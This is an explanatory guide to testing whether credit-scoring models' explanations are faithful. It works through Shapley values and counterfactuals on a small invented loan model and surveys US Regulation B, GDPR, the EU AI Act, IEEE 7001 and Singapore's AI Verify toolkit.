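# Testing whether an AI system can explain its decisions: methods, toolkits and what the results prove

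## What counts as explaining a decision

Banks use machine-learning models, programs fitted to the records of past borrowers, to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. When a bank refuses someone because of this prediction, at least three parties may want a reason. The applicant wants to know what counted against them, whether their record is correct and what they could change. The bank's staff have to answer complaints, decide whether to overrule the model, and find the fault if the model was wrong. An auditor wants to know whether the reasons the bank gives applicants are the ones that led to the model's output.

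Each of them receives an *explanation*, which is information given to a person about why a system produced a particular output, or how it behaves in general. *Explainability* is the degree to which someone can explain a system's outputs to a stated audience for a stated purpose, so a model can be explainable to its developers but not to the bank's customers. *Assurance* is the work of collecting and presenting evidence that a system has the properties people require of it, such as safety, fairness or explainability. Evidence of explainability is harder to collect than it looks, because an explanation can be clear and convincing but still be wrong about what the model did.

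### Where usage varies

The related term *interpretability* has no settled meaning. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, uses "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings arrived there. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, reverses the two, using "explainability" for how and "interpretability" for why. TS 6254 (2025), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, puts everything under "explainability" and notes that some circles call the same thing "interpretability".

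Anyone auditing against a written requirement needs to know which meaning is intended. A contract that requires an "interpretable" model could mean a model whose workings a person can follow, or merely one that gives a reason with each decision. It is safer to write out the question the bank must be able to answer than to rely on the word. Where interpretability does need to be distinguished from explainability, the more useful definition is the one Pérez-Cruz and colleagues adopt, that interpretability is how far a person can understand the model's inner workings.

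*Transparency* is broader. ISO/IEC uses the term to mean that the people concerned with a system receive appropriate information about it, which can include its data sources, design goals, performance and limitations. A bank could publish all of that without telling an applicant why it refused them.

There is also a gap in the ISO/IEC definition of an explanation. It covers two things. One is a statement of what affected the system's decision, which the specification calls a rationale. The other is a justification, meaning information that would be enough to choose that decision, with no assumption about what the system took into account. A bank that relied on the second branch could give the applicant a perfectly good reason for refusing which the model never used. (Researchers who test explanations use "rationale" more narrowly, for a short list of input features named as the reasons, without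 numbers. That is the sense of the word from here on.)

### One decision or the whole model

A *local* explanation concerns a single decision, such as the refusal of one applicant. A *global* explanation describes how the model behaves across applicants. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Interpretability requirements*, part of the University of York's guidance on assuring autonomous systems, says that end users need local explanations and that developers mostly need global ones, with some local ones for edge cases. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues make much the same division and group model validators and regulators with developers. An auditor checking refusal letters will probably need both kinds, because each letter explains one decision but a pattern of misleading letters spans many.

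Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some models are simple enough to read, so the model is its own explanation. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a NIST report, counts decision trees and regression models among them. A person can also trace one applicant's data through such a model to get a local explanation. Other models need separate software to produce an explanation afterwards. These *post hoc* methods often work without access to the model's internals, using only the inputs they submit and the outputs they get back.

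Researchers disagree about whether a bank gives up accuracy by choosing a readable model. Phillips and colleagues report that some see a trade-off, while the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that in many cases there is none. ISO/IEC points out that being able to open a model's file does not usually make its millions of parameters intelligible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, go further and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking. Their example is attention, a component of language-processing models that assigns a weight to each word. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on whether they reflect what the model does.

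### A loan model small enough to check by hand

In this invented example, a lender's model predicts an applicant's risk of default from three adverse features: missed payments (M), high debt (D) and short credit history (C). Each is either present or absent, so there are eight possible combinations. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 40 percent.

| Adverse features present | Predicted default risk (%) | Decision |
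|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Approve |
| C | 30 | Approve |
| M | 50 | Refuse |
| D | 50 | Refuse |
| M and D | 50 | Refuse |
| M and C | 70 | Refuse |
| D and C | 70 | Refuse |
| M, D and C | 70 | Refuse |

This model is simple enough to read. It starts at 10, adds 40 if the applicant has missed payments, high debt or both, and adds 20 for a short credit history. The applicant has all three, so they score 70 and are refused. A real credit model may have far more inputs and no such simple rule, so suppose the bank can only submit applications and see the scores.

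Clearing one feature at a time can fail to show what each feature did. Clearing M leaves the score at 70 because D alone keeps the 40-point penalty in place, and clearing D leaves it at 70 because M does the same. Clearing C lowers it to 50. This method therefore attributes nothing to missed payments or debt, and it explains only 20 of the 60 points that separate this applicant from a clean record. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes the same problem, in which changing one factor at a time attributes a penalty to neither factor when either is enough to trigger it.

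*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, avoid it. They are a form of *attribution*, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its influence on the output. The calculation starts from a *reference input*, the values that replace features when a test "removes" them. Here the reference is an applicant with no adverse features, whose score is 10 percent. The calculation switches on the real applicant's features one at a time and records how much the score rises at each step. In the order M, D, C, M adds 40 points (from 10 to 50), D adds nothing, and C adds 20 (from 50 to 70). The same steps are then repeated for every other possible order.

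| Order of switching on | M adds | D adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, D, C | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| M, C, D | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| D, M, C | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| D, C, M | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| C, M, D | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| C, D, M | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Total | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Average over six orders | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Each feature gets 20. The three values always add up to 60, the difference between the reference score and the applicant's, because the score starts at 10 and ends at 70 in every order.

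The calculation takes eight scores with three features but would take over a million with twenty, so in practice software estimates the values using a family of methods called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which SHAP and feature importance were the most widely used explanation methods among UK financial firms. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo have proposed using a Shapley calculation of this kind to choose the reasons given in refusal notices, with an approved applicant's profile as the reference.

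The three 20s describe the risk score, not the decision. Clearing C alone would lower the risk by 20 points, but clearing M or D alone would not. In the first table, any two rows that differ only in C, a short credit history, are 20 points apart in risk but have the same decision. If the same six-order calculation is run on the decision, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, M and D get one half each and C gets zero.

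A *rationale* for this refusal would be "missed payments and high debt", which contains no numbers and is about the right length for a letter. Banks can derive a rationale from an attribution by taking the features with the highest values, but here all three tie, so an arbitrary tie-break might produce "missed payments and short credit history" instead. An applicant who responded by clearing the missed payments and waiting for a longer credit history would score 50 and be refused again.

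A *counterfactual* describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. This applicant would have got the loan with neither missed payments nor high debt, because the predicted risk would have been 30 percent. No smaller change works, since clearing M or D alone leaves the risk at 70 and clearing C alone leaves it at 50. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think that counterfactuals may suit consumers better than technical explanations do, and give the example of a mortgage that the lender would have approved if the applicant's average debt had been 15 percent lower. Lenders also have a reason to like counterfactuals, which need not reveal the model's inner workings, as Phillips and colleagues note. But a counterfactual can leave out factors that contributed to the decision. This one omits credit history, which accounts for 20 of the applicant's 70 points.

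### Faithful and plausible

Suppose the bank writes to the applicant, "We refused your application because of your short credit history." The applicant would probably believe this, but the table shows that the bank approves people whose only adverse feature is a short history, and that it would have refused this applicant even with a longer one.

Now suppose the letter reads, "Clearing your missed payments would not, by itself, lower your risk score at all." This accurately describes what the model does, though many applicants would think it was a mistake.

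*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. The first letter is plausible but unfaithful, and the second is faithful but implausible. Jacovi and Goldberg are usually cited for the distinction, although they credit earlier work, including Herman's *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017). Herman separated "descriptive" explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from "persuasive" ones, which match it less closely in order to suit the user.

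An explanation can be unfaithful even when nobody intends to deceive. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which one component makes the decision and another, trained on explanations written by people, produces a text to go with it. The second component learns what explanations sound like, but nothing in its training ties the text to what the first component did. The reasons a language model gives for its own answers raise a similar worry. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge acts on it and has no reason to doubt it.

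Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation is good cannot test its faithfulness. A person who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with the reasons an expert would have given does not test faithfulness either, because models make mistakes, and a faithful explanation of a mistaken decision should look wrong.

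Better decisions by users are weak evidence that an explanation describes the model accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights the words in a text that supposedly drove the model's answer. It actually highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although every highlight misdescribes the model. The case is fictional and extreme, but it shows that usefulness and faithfulness need separate tests.

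*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examines training methods that use explanations to steer a model away from shortcuts, which are features that happen to correlate with the right answer. Some of these methods made explanations more plausible but improved their measured faithfulness less consistently. One made models more robust to a change in the shortcut, but the measured faithfulness of their explanations fell. Credit models may behave differently from the models in these controlled experiments, but the results give an auditor little reason to infer faithfulness from plausibility or robustness. High measured faithfulness indicates that an explanation captures how the model decides, but not that the model relies on the evidence it should. A faithful explanation of a lending model can therefore show a bank that the model is flawed.

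Plausibility still has value, because a complete and exact account of a large model would be useless to the applicant. Phillips and colleagues accept that a brief explanation may leave out detail that only experts need. ISO/IEC allow an explanation for an end user to favour comprehension, and the aspects of the input that the user can control, over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. That seems reasonable for a letter about how to qualify next time. It is much less reasonable when the letter is evidence of why the bank refused, which is the purpose of the US requirement that creditors state their principal reasons. Herman suggests producing the most faithful explanation the format permits, and only then simplifying it for its readers. Evaluators can measure how well the explanation matches the model before it is simplified, and the bank can see afterwards how much faithfulness was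 lost.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation shorter than the model must leave something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect a determined critic to find some input on which any given method fails. They want evaluators to ask how faithful a method is, for which model and task, and on what range of inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a language model's decision process cannot be observed directly, so researchers measure faithfulness with proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Several common proxies involve changing the input and observing how the score changes, as the lender did above by clearing one feature at a time.

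### What the explanation is for, and the order of an assessment

How much faithfulness is enough, and about what, depends on the job the explanation has to do. The University of York's *Explainability*, a page of its assurance guidance, sets the objective that a system's operators can provide explanations of its decisions when required, and lists four purposes:

- **Explain to justify.** Assurance or regulation may call for a justification of a particular decision. The refusal letter belongs here.
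- **Explain to correct.** When a model makes errors during training, such as putting a case in the wrong class, developers may need to know why before they can correct them.
- **Explain to improve.** An account of the model's decisions may show developers where a change would raise its performance most effectively.
- **Explain to discover.** Developers may need to know which parameters or characteristics have a significant effect on what the model learns.

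Only the first has much to do with the applicant. The other three serve the people who build the model, and for them an explanation that looks odd may be the most valuable kind. Ward's *Interpretability techniques*, another page of the York guidance, distinguishes explanations used after a harmful decision to find out what went wrong from those used to prevent the next one.

Once the purpose is clear, an assessment has four steps: state the claim, produce the explanation, test it, and report the result. The claim has to come first because, as Shanklin and colleagues argue, faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and an explanation can only be accurate about something definite. The attribution "M 20, D 20, C 20" is not definite enough on its own. It is correct as a statement of each feature's average contribution over all orders, but as a forecast of what happens when the applicant clears one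 feature, it is wrong for two features out of three. An auditor who runs the test before choosing between these readings can pick the one that gives the verdict they want.

The bank might claim that its refusal letter, which cites "missed payments and high debt", names the smallest set of features whose removal would have led to an approval. To test this, the auditor resubmits the application with both cleared and gets 30 percent, an approval, then tries each smaller change and gets a refusal every time. If the letter had instead named missed payments and short credit history, the resubmitted application would have scored 50 percent and the claim would have failed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires that any check on an explanation be able to refute it as well as support it. The auditor then reports the claim with the reference input, the scores and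 the applicants covered, so that others can repeat the test on the same model.

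## Turning an explanation requirement into a testable claim

The bank had said exactly what it meant by the refusal letter naming missed payments and high debt, so the letter could fail a test. Laws and standards are rarely that exact. They call for reasons, meaningful information or transparency, and someone has to turn those words into a claim about the model that a test result could contradict. US credit law needs less of this interpretation than most.

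### Refusal letters under US law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US law against discrimination in lending, entitles refused applicants to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, calls a refusal an *adverse action* and requires the lender to give the principal reasons for it.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, publishes an official interpretation of it. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that used a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and must name every factor that was a principal reason. It must give the real reason, such as the age of a car in the CFPB's example, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The explanation therefore has to be faithful,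 even if that makes it less plausible to the applicant.

Regulation B does not require a specific number of reasons in the letter, though the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender also need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the letter can list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. An accurate letter may therefore be of little use to someone who wants to know what to change.

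An auditor must also find out which part of the lender's process produced the refusal. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses them, the reasons in the refusal letter must come from the employee's review, even if the model had scored the same factors. If the score is borderline and an employee makes the final decision, the reasons must come from both the score and the employee's review. The auditor can run the model to test only the reasons that came from it.

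"Principal" is the hardest word to test. The CFPB describes two methods of choosing the principal reasons, and accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one. Both of the CFPB's methods assume a scorecard, in which each factor earns the applicant some points, and both pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. One uses the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average among all applicants.

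These two methods can disagree. In this invented scorecard the pass mark is 60 and the applicant has 30 points.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average at or just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 10 | 25 | 15 | 22 | 12 |
| Debt | 15 | 20 | 5 | 28 | 13 |
| Length of credit history | 5 | 16 | 11 | 12 | 7 |

If the letter gives two reasons, the first method selects payment record and length of credit history, and the second selects debt and payment record. An auditor can't call either letter wrong without knowing which method the lender said it would use.

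In the loan model with missed payments (M), high debt (D) and short credit history (C), missed payments don't add a fixed number of points, because their effect on the score depends on whether the applicant also has high debt. Neither of the CFPB's methods therefore applies directly. A lender with such a model has to choose how to divide the score among the factors, as the Wells Fargo researchers did with Shapley values, and that choice becomes part of the claim.

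### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB used to give lenders more direct advice about machine learning. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that the duty to give specific and accurate reasons applies whatever technology a lender uses, and that a lender cannot defend itself by pleading that it does not understand its own model. An endnote dealt with post hoc explanations. These only approximate the model, the bureau wrote, so lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. A second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), took up the question of whether lenders using AI could rely on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms when none of the listed reasons was accurate. (The regulation's own notes on those forms already rule out ticking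 the closest reason.)

In May 2025 the bureau withdrew both circulars along with 65 other guidance documents. The National Consumer Law Center, NCLC (2025), lists the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 one. NCLC argues that the withdrawal amounts to a pause for review, that it did not criticize any document's content, and that it left Regulation B and the official interpretation unchanged. NCLC has an interest in this reading because it writes for consumer lawyers who would like to keep citing the circulars, but Shanklin and colleagues also conclude that the withdrawal did not affect the statute or the official interpretation.

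The bureau then amended Regulation B itself. According to the summary on the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the April 2026 amendment removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice with a discriminatory effect could be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special purpose credit programmes. The changes took effect on 21 July 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that a court challenge is under way, with deadlines for written arguments running until January 2027.

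None of these changes concerns refusal letters, which lenders must still send. Intentional discrimination also remains banned, and Shanklin and colleagues identify it as the main target of the notice requirement. In their account, Congress expected that lenders who had to explain themselves would be less likely to discriminate, which only works if a lender cannot hide the real reason behind a harmless one. A separate rule of May 2026 removed the reasons for denial from the data lenders must report on small-business loans, so outside researchers have lost one possible way to look for patterns in those reasons.

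Lenders no longer have an explicit instruction to validate post hoc explanations, but the accuracy requirement still applies. It is hard to see how a lender could be confident of meeting it with an unchecked approximation.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. In the dispute, summarised in the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had neither supplied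 the meaningful information nor properly explained why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice.

The Court of Justice answered that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The court said it could be appropriate to give a counterfactual, telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation.

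No explanation could be more faithful than the algorithm itself, so a European claim needs a test of whether people understand the explanation as well as a test against the model. The European duty also goes further than the American one because it covers how the data were used. Accuracy was also part of the dispute, and the full judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), lists verification of the information's accuracy among its subjects.

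If a company objects that an accurate answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. An authority might therefore be able to check an explanation against material the applicant never sees.

The EU's AI Act adds two further duties. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the organisation that develops it or has it developed, to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 86 applies when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects someone to the detriment of their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision,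 unless other EU law already provides this right. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring that could deny someone a loan as an example of a high-risk use.

Articles 13 and 86 may not apply from the same date. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for both, but amendments in 2026 moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. Article 13 is one of those duties. Article 86 is in a different chapter, on enforcement, and unless the amendments moved it too, applicants have had the right it grants since August 2026, sixteen months before Article 13 applies to the systems that score them. A bank should check both dates in the amended Article 113, which sets the timetable.

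The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, and the Alan Turing Institute distinguish six kinds of explanation in their guidance. One gives the reasons for a decision. The others cover who is responsible, what data the organisation used, and what it did about fairness, safety and performance, and the system's impact. An organisation could write much of this from its own records, but checking the reasons for a particular decision has to involve the model.

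The table below turns some of these duties into statements about the loan model that a test could refute. They are examples, and a lawyer might word them differently.

| Duty | Statement | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B: name only factors actually scored | Every reason in the letter is an input to the model | The letter cites length of residence, which the model does not use |
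| Regulation B: leave out no principal reason | By the lender's stated method, no unnamed factor ranks above a named one | The auditor repeats the ranking and finds debt above a reason in the letter |
| GDPR: which data, and how | The model uses missed payments, debt and credit history, and no other personal data | Changing only the applicant's postcode changes the score |
| GDPR: the effect of different data | With neither missed payments nor high debt, this applicant would have got the loan | The model refuses the amended application |
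| AI Act, Article 86: the system's role | The score alone decided the refusal | Records show that an employee reviewed the case and could have approved it |

Checking the first statement requires only a list of the model's inputs, and checking the last requires records of what staff did. To check the other three, someone has to run the model or repeat a calculation.

### What the standards make testable

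Like laws, some standards lack precision and leave users to supply most of it. Phillips and colleagues set out four principles for NIST in 2021. *Explanation* means that a system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. *Meaningful* means that the intended recipients understand the explanations. *Explanation accuracy* means that the explanations correctly reflect why the system produced its output, or how it works. *Knowledge limits* means that the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident of its output.

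The letter that gave short credit history as the only reason for a refusal satisfies the first principle, which sets no standard of quality. It also satisfies the second if applicants understand it. Only the third principle, explanation accuracy, rules it out, and Phillips and colleagues set no threshold for that principle. They wrote that researchers were still developing measures of accuracy, and they wanted those measures to be flexible. A bank that reports following the four principles therefore hasn't made a testable claim until it chooses a measure for the third and says what result would be too low.

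The 2025 specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 covers approaches and methods that can meet different stakeholders' explainability objectives, with guidance on where they apply. A bank can use it to choose a method but must still set its own threshold.

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the engineering association IEEE, is much more definite. Winfield and colleagues' *IEEE P7001* (2021), a paper on the draft, explains that the drafters wanted levels of transparency that an assessor could test objectively, for any system from a care robot to loan recommendation software. The draft distinguishes five groups of stakeholders: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most achievable). At each level, the assessor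 decides whether the required property is demonstrably present.

The paper gives this shortened version of the levels for users, worded for robots.

| Level | What users must have |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual setting out how the robot will behave in different circumstances |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" |
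| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" |
| 5 | Not defined |

The levels for users are not cumulative, so a designer can provide the visualisation without the manual. For accident investigators, each level includes the ones below it. Level 2 is a time-stamped log of the robot's sensor inputs, user commands and physical actions, level 3 adds the robot's high-level decisions, and level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions.

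Winfield and colleagues assess the transparency of RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with cameras for eyes, an internet connection and a chatbot. An earlier risk assessment found, among other things, that a child might come to believe the toy cared for them, and recommended adding a data recorder. Winfield and colleagues assume that the designers have added it.

| Group | Levels met | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
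| Users | 1, 2 | A manual for parents that covers the risks, and an interactive online guide for parents and children |
| General public | 1 | The toy announces itself as a robot when it powers up or wakes |
| Certification agencies | 2 | Certification against a toy safety standard, with descriptions of the system and its validation |
| Accident investigators | 2 | A data logging system |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An ethical risk assessment that they can consult |

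RoboTED reaches at least level 1 for every group without explaining anything it did. Users get a manual and a guide, and investigators get a log that contains no reasons. That may be adequate for a toy. Winfield and colleagues expect the level a system needs to depend on the harm it could do, and they want designers to justify leaving out the higher levels. They also warn against reporting only that a system "complies", because under the draft a system can comply by reaching level 1 for one group.

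The Australian Government's technical standard for AI instead requires agencies to test explanations with people. Criterion 98, in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 27*, calls for explainability and transparency testing "as per the requirements". Agencies must test that the target audience can understand the AI's outputs, using a diverse and representative set of test subjects, and that the right information is available to the right user. This is better than checking that a manual exists, since applicants may not understand a letter that its author thinks is perfectly clear. But the criterion does not require agencies to compare an explanation with the system's behaviour, so the false letter about credit history could pass with every test subject. An agency that wants to exclude such letters can write accuracy into its own requirements, and would then have to test for it under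 Criterion 98.

### Why having an explanation facility is not enough

Suppose the bank puts a button labelled "Why was I refused?" on its website, and the button always shows "short credit history". An assessor using the users' scale would press the button, see an explanation of the last decision and record level 3.

The answer is wrong for every applicant the model refuses. Three of the six feature combinations that lead to a refusal do not include a short credit history. In the other three, the model would still have refused the applicant with a longer credit history.

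The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information that is, among other things, honest, and Winfield and colleagues write that information must be neither false nor deceptive to comply. An assessor who knew that the button gave false answers could therefore refuse to award the level. But the level test establishes only whether the facility exists, and the paper describes no procedure for comparing its answers with the system's decisions. The bank might also believe the button's answers. If faulty explanation software produced them, nobody would have intended to deceive anyone, and neither the bank nor the assessor would have a reason to check.

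The drafters had good reasons to choose a present-or-absent test. They needed requirements general enough for all autonomous systems and precise enough to give a yes or no. They report that they sometimes found it hard to foresee why a group would want transparency, and that without a purpose they could not easily decide how to measure compliance. The test takes little effort and identifies systems that offer users no explanation. It is a reasonable first check, provided that nobody treats level 3 as evidence that the answers are true. The drafters cite a study in which explanation tools made people over-confident in a model, so a "why" button whose answers nobody has checked might leave some users worse off than a manual would.

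Level 4 is easier to check for accuracy, because the answer to a "what would you do if…?" question is a prediction. If the bank tells an applicant with all three adverse features, through its website, that clearing the missed payments would get them the loan, the auditor can submit the application with that change and see that the model still rejects it. "Why" answers can be tested in the same way once the bank states what they imply about other applications.

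### A template claim for the loan model

A claim about the refusal letters could take this form.

| Part of the claim | For the loan model |
|---|---|
| Decision | The model refuses a consumer loan because the predicted risk is above 40 percent, and no employee reviews the case |
| Audience | The refused applicant |
| Purpose | To tell the applicant which adverse features led to the refusal |
| Form of explanation | A rationale: a letter naming one or more of missed payments, high debt and short credit history |
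| What it asserts about the model | Clearing the named features, with everything else unchanged, would have led to an approval, and clearing any other set of the same size or smaller would not |
| What counts as failure | Any refused application that the model still refuses once the named features are cleared, or that it approves after the clearing of a different set of the same size or smaller |

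The eight scores in the loan table are enough to test this claim for every possible applicant. The letter should name missed payments for applicants with M but not D, high debt for those with D but not M, and both for those with M and D. A real model has too many combinations to test them all, so the claim would also need a sample of applications and a failure rate the bank will accept.

Suppose the bank's software writes each letter by naming the two features with the highest Shapley values. For an applicant with missed payments and a short credit history, the missed payments get 40 and the short history gets 20, so the letter names both. Clearing both would lead to an approval, but so would clearing the missed payments alone, which brings the risk score down to 30, so the claim fails. The same letter would pass if the bank had claimed only that each named feature raised the applicant's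 risk score. That weaker claim does not serve the stated purpose, because an applicant who relied on the letter might wait years for a longer credit history that they did not need.

A bank can also write a claim that is bound to pass, such as that the Shapley values add up to the right total. This is true of any model, so confirming it checks only the arithmetic, not whether the letter gives the right reasons.

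If the audience or the purpose changes, the rest of the claim has to be rewritten. A developer looking for errors in the risk score might want an attribution instead, and the claim would then have to specify the reference input and how to read the numbers. For applicants in the EU, the bank would need a second claim, that applicants can understand from the letter how the bank used their data. It would have to test this claim with people.

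Even if every letter passes, the bank has not shown that it complies with Regulation B. Under the template, a reason is principal only if it changed the decision, so no letter mentions credit history, although a short one adds 20 points to an applicant's risk. Both of the CFPB's methods compare points, not decisions, so a regulator could conclude that credit history was a principal reason for refusing the applicant with all three features, and that the bank left it out. No test of the model can settle that question, so the bank's lawyers have to choose a reading of "principal", and the auditor should record it as part of the claim before running any tests.

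## What assurance toolkits test today

Once a bank has written down what its refusal letters claim about the model, an auditor can use an assurance toolkit to check the claim. These toolkits offer *technical tests*, in which software runs on the model and returns values, and *process checks*, in which someone confirms from documents that the organisation took a required step.

A technical test of explainability can either produce an explanation or evaluate one. The Shapley calculation that gave the refused applicant three values of 20 produced an explanation. Resubmitting the application with the missed payments and high debt cleared evaluated one, by checking whether the model would then approve it. If a report states only that a company completed an explainability test, readers can't tell which kind it was.

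Singapore's AI Verify is a good toolkit to examine closely, because its makers have published the checklist, the software and a complete sample report.

### What AI Verify asks for

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* covers 11 principles, including transparency, explainability, robustness and fairness. For each, it lists the outcomes a company should achieve, the processes that lead to them and the evidence the company should keep. It lists two processes for explainability.

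Process 2.1.1 applies only to traditional AI, such as a model that predicts loan defaults, and not to generative AI, which produces text or images. The company must use a technical tool to find out how much each feature contributes to the model's output. The metric is "Values obtained from technical tools", so any values from a tool satisfy it. The bank could meet it by submitting the three 20s or three different numbers from a faulty program.

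Process 2.2.1 covers both traditional and generative AI. A company that chooses a less explainable model must document its reasons, the risks and the trade-offs. The process also calls for explanation techniques, such as counterfactual prompts and word clouds, as part of continuous improvement. But the evidence it lists concerns only the choice of model, so a company could pass without showing results from any of these techniques.

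The framework recommends that companies prefer models that can better explain their output, such as a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) with open weights, which are parameters anyone can download. Open weights help researchers study a model, but they don't explain anything to an applicant.

The check most relevant to a refusal letter is process 1.1.4, under transparency. It is meant to ensure that companies tell people which factors led to a decision, and companies can meet it with documents showing that they did. The bank could submit its false letter about a short credit history, because the process doesn't include checking whether the stated factors were the real ones.

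The online version of the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, last updated in May 2025, has 106 checks, including 15 for transparency, 17 for safety and one for explainability. The restriction on process 2.1.1 matters more than these counts, because it leaves a company that uses a language model with no technical test of explainability to run.

### How the SHAP plug-in runs

Companies with traditional models can run the technical test in the AI Verify Toolkit. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works*, the software loads a saved model file and tests the model as a black box. The AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* lists three explainability methods, all for data in tables:

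- **SHAP** estimates Shapley values.
- **Partial dependence** sets a feature to the same value for everyone, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values.
- **Accumulated local effects** adds up how the predictions change as a feature's value rises in small steps.

All three produce explanations. None evaluates them.

The AI Verify Foundation's *SHAP Toolbox* lists the settings for the SHAP plug-in. The user supplies the model, the test data and a background dataset, sets the number of rows to use from each dataset, and chooses between a global and a local explanation.

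Background data takes the place of a single reference input. SHAP's *API Reference*, the documentation of the most widely used SHAP software, describes a method for tables that removes a feature by averaging over the background data. The earlier calculation compared the refused applicant with one person who had a clean record, whereas a calculation with background data compares the applicant with a mixture of people and can give a different answer.

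Suppose the background for the loan model contains one applicant of each of the eight types. Their average risk is 50 percent, so the Shapley values for the applicant with all three adverse features now add up to 20 points, the difference between that average and the applicant's risk of 70 percent. A short credit history adds 10 points in every order. Missed payments and high debt each add 10 points if they come before the other and nothing if they come after it, so each averages 5.

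| Calculation | Missed payments | High debt | Short credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with all three features, compared with a clean record | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The same applicant, compared with the eight-type background | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Average size of the values over all eight types, same background | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first two rows are both correct, but they measure different things. If the bank gave only the top reason in its letters and took it from the second row, that reason would be "short credit history", which never changes this model's decision.

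The global setting gives results like the third row. It averages the size of each feature's effect and ignores whether the feature raised or lowered each person's score. The chart for the loan model would therefore have three bars of equal length, although missed payments or high debt can each cause a refusal alone and a short credit history cannot. The three partial dependence graphs would also be identical, because adding any one of the features raises the average risk from 40 to 60 percent.

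The local setting explains what the documentation calls "a random data point". No setting lets an auditor select the applicant whose refusal letter they need to check, though supplying a test file that contains only that applicant might work.

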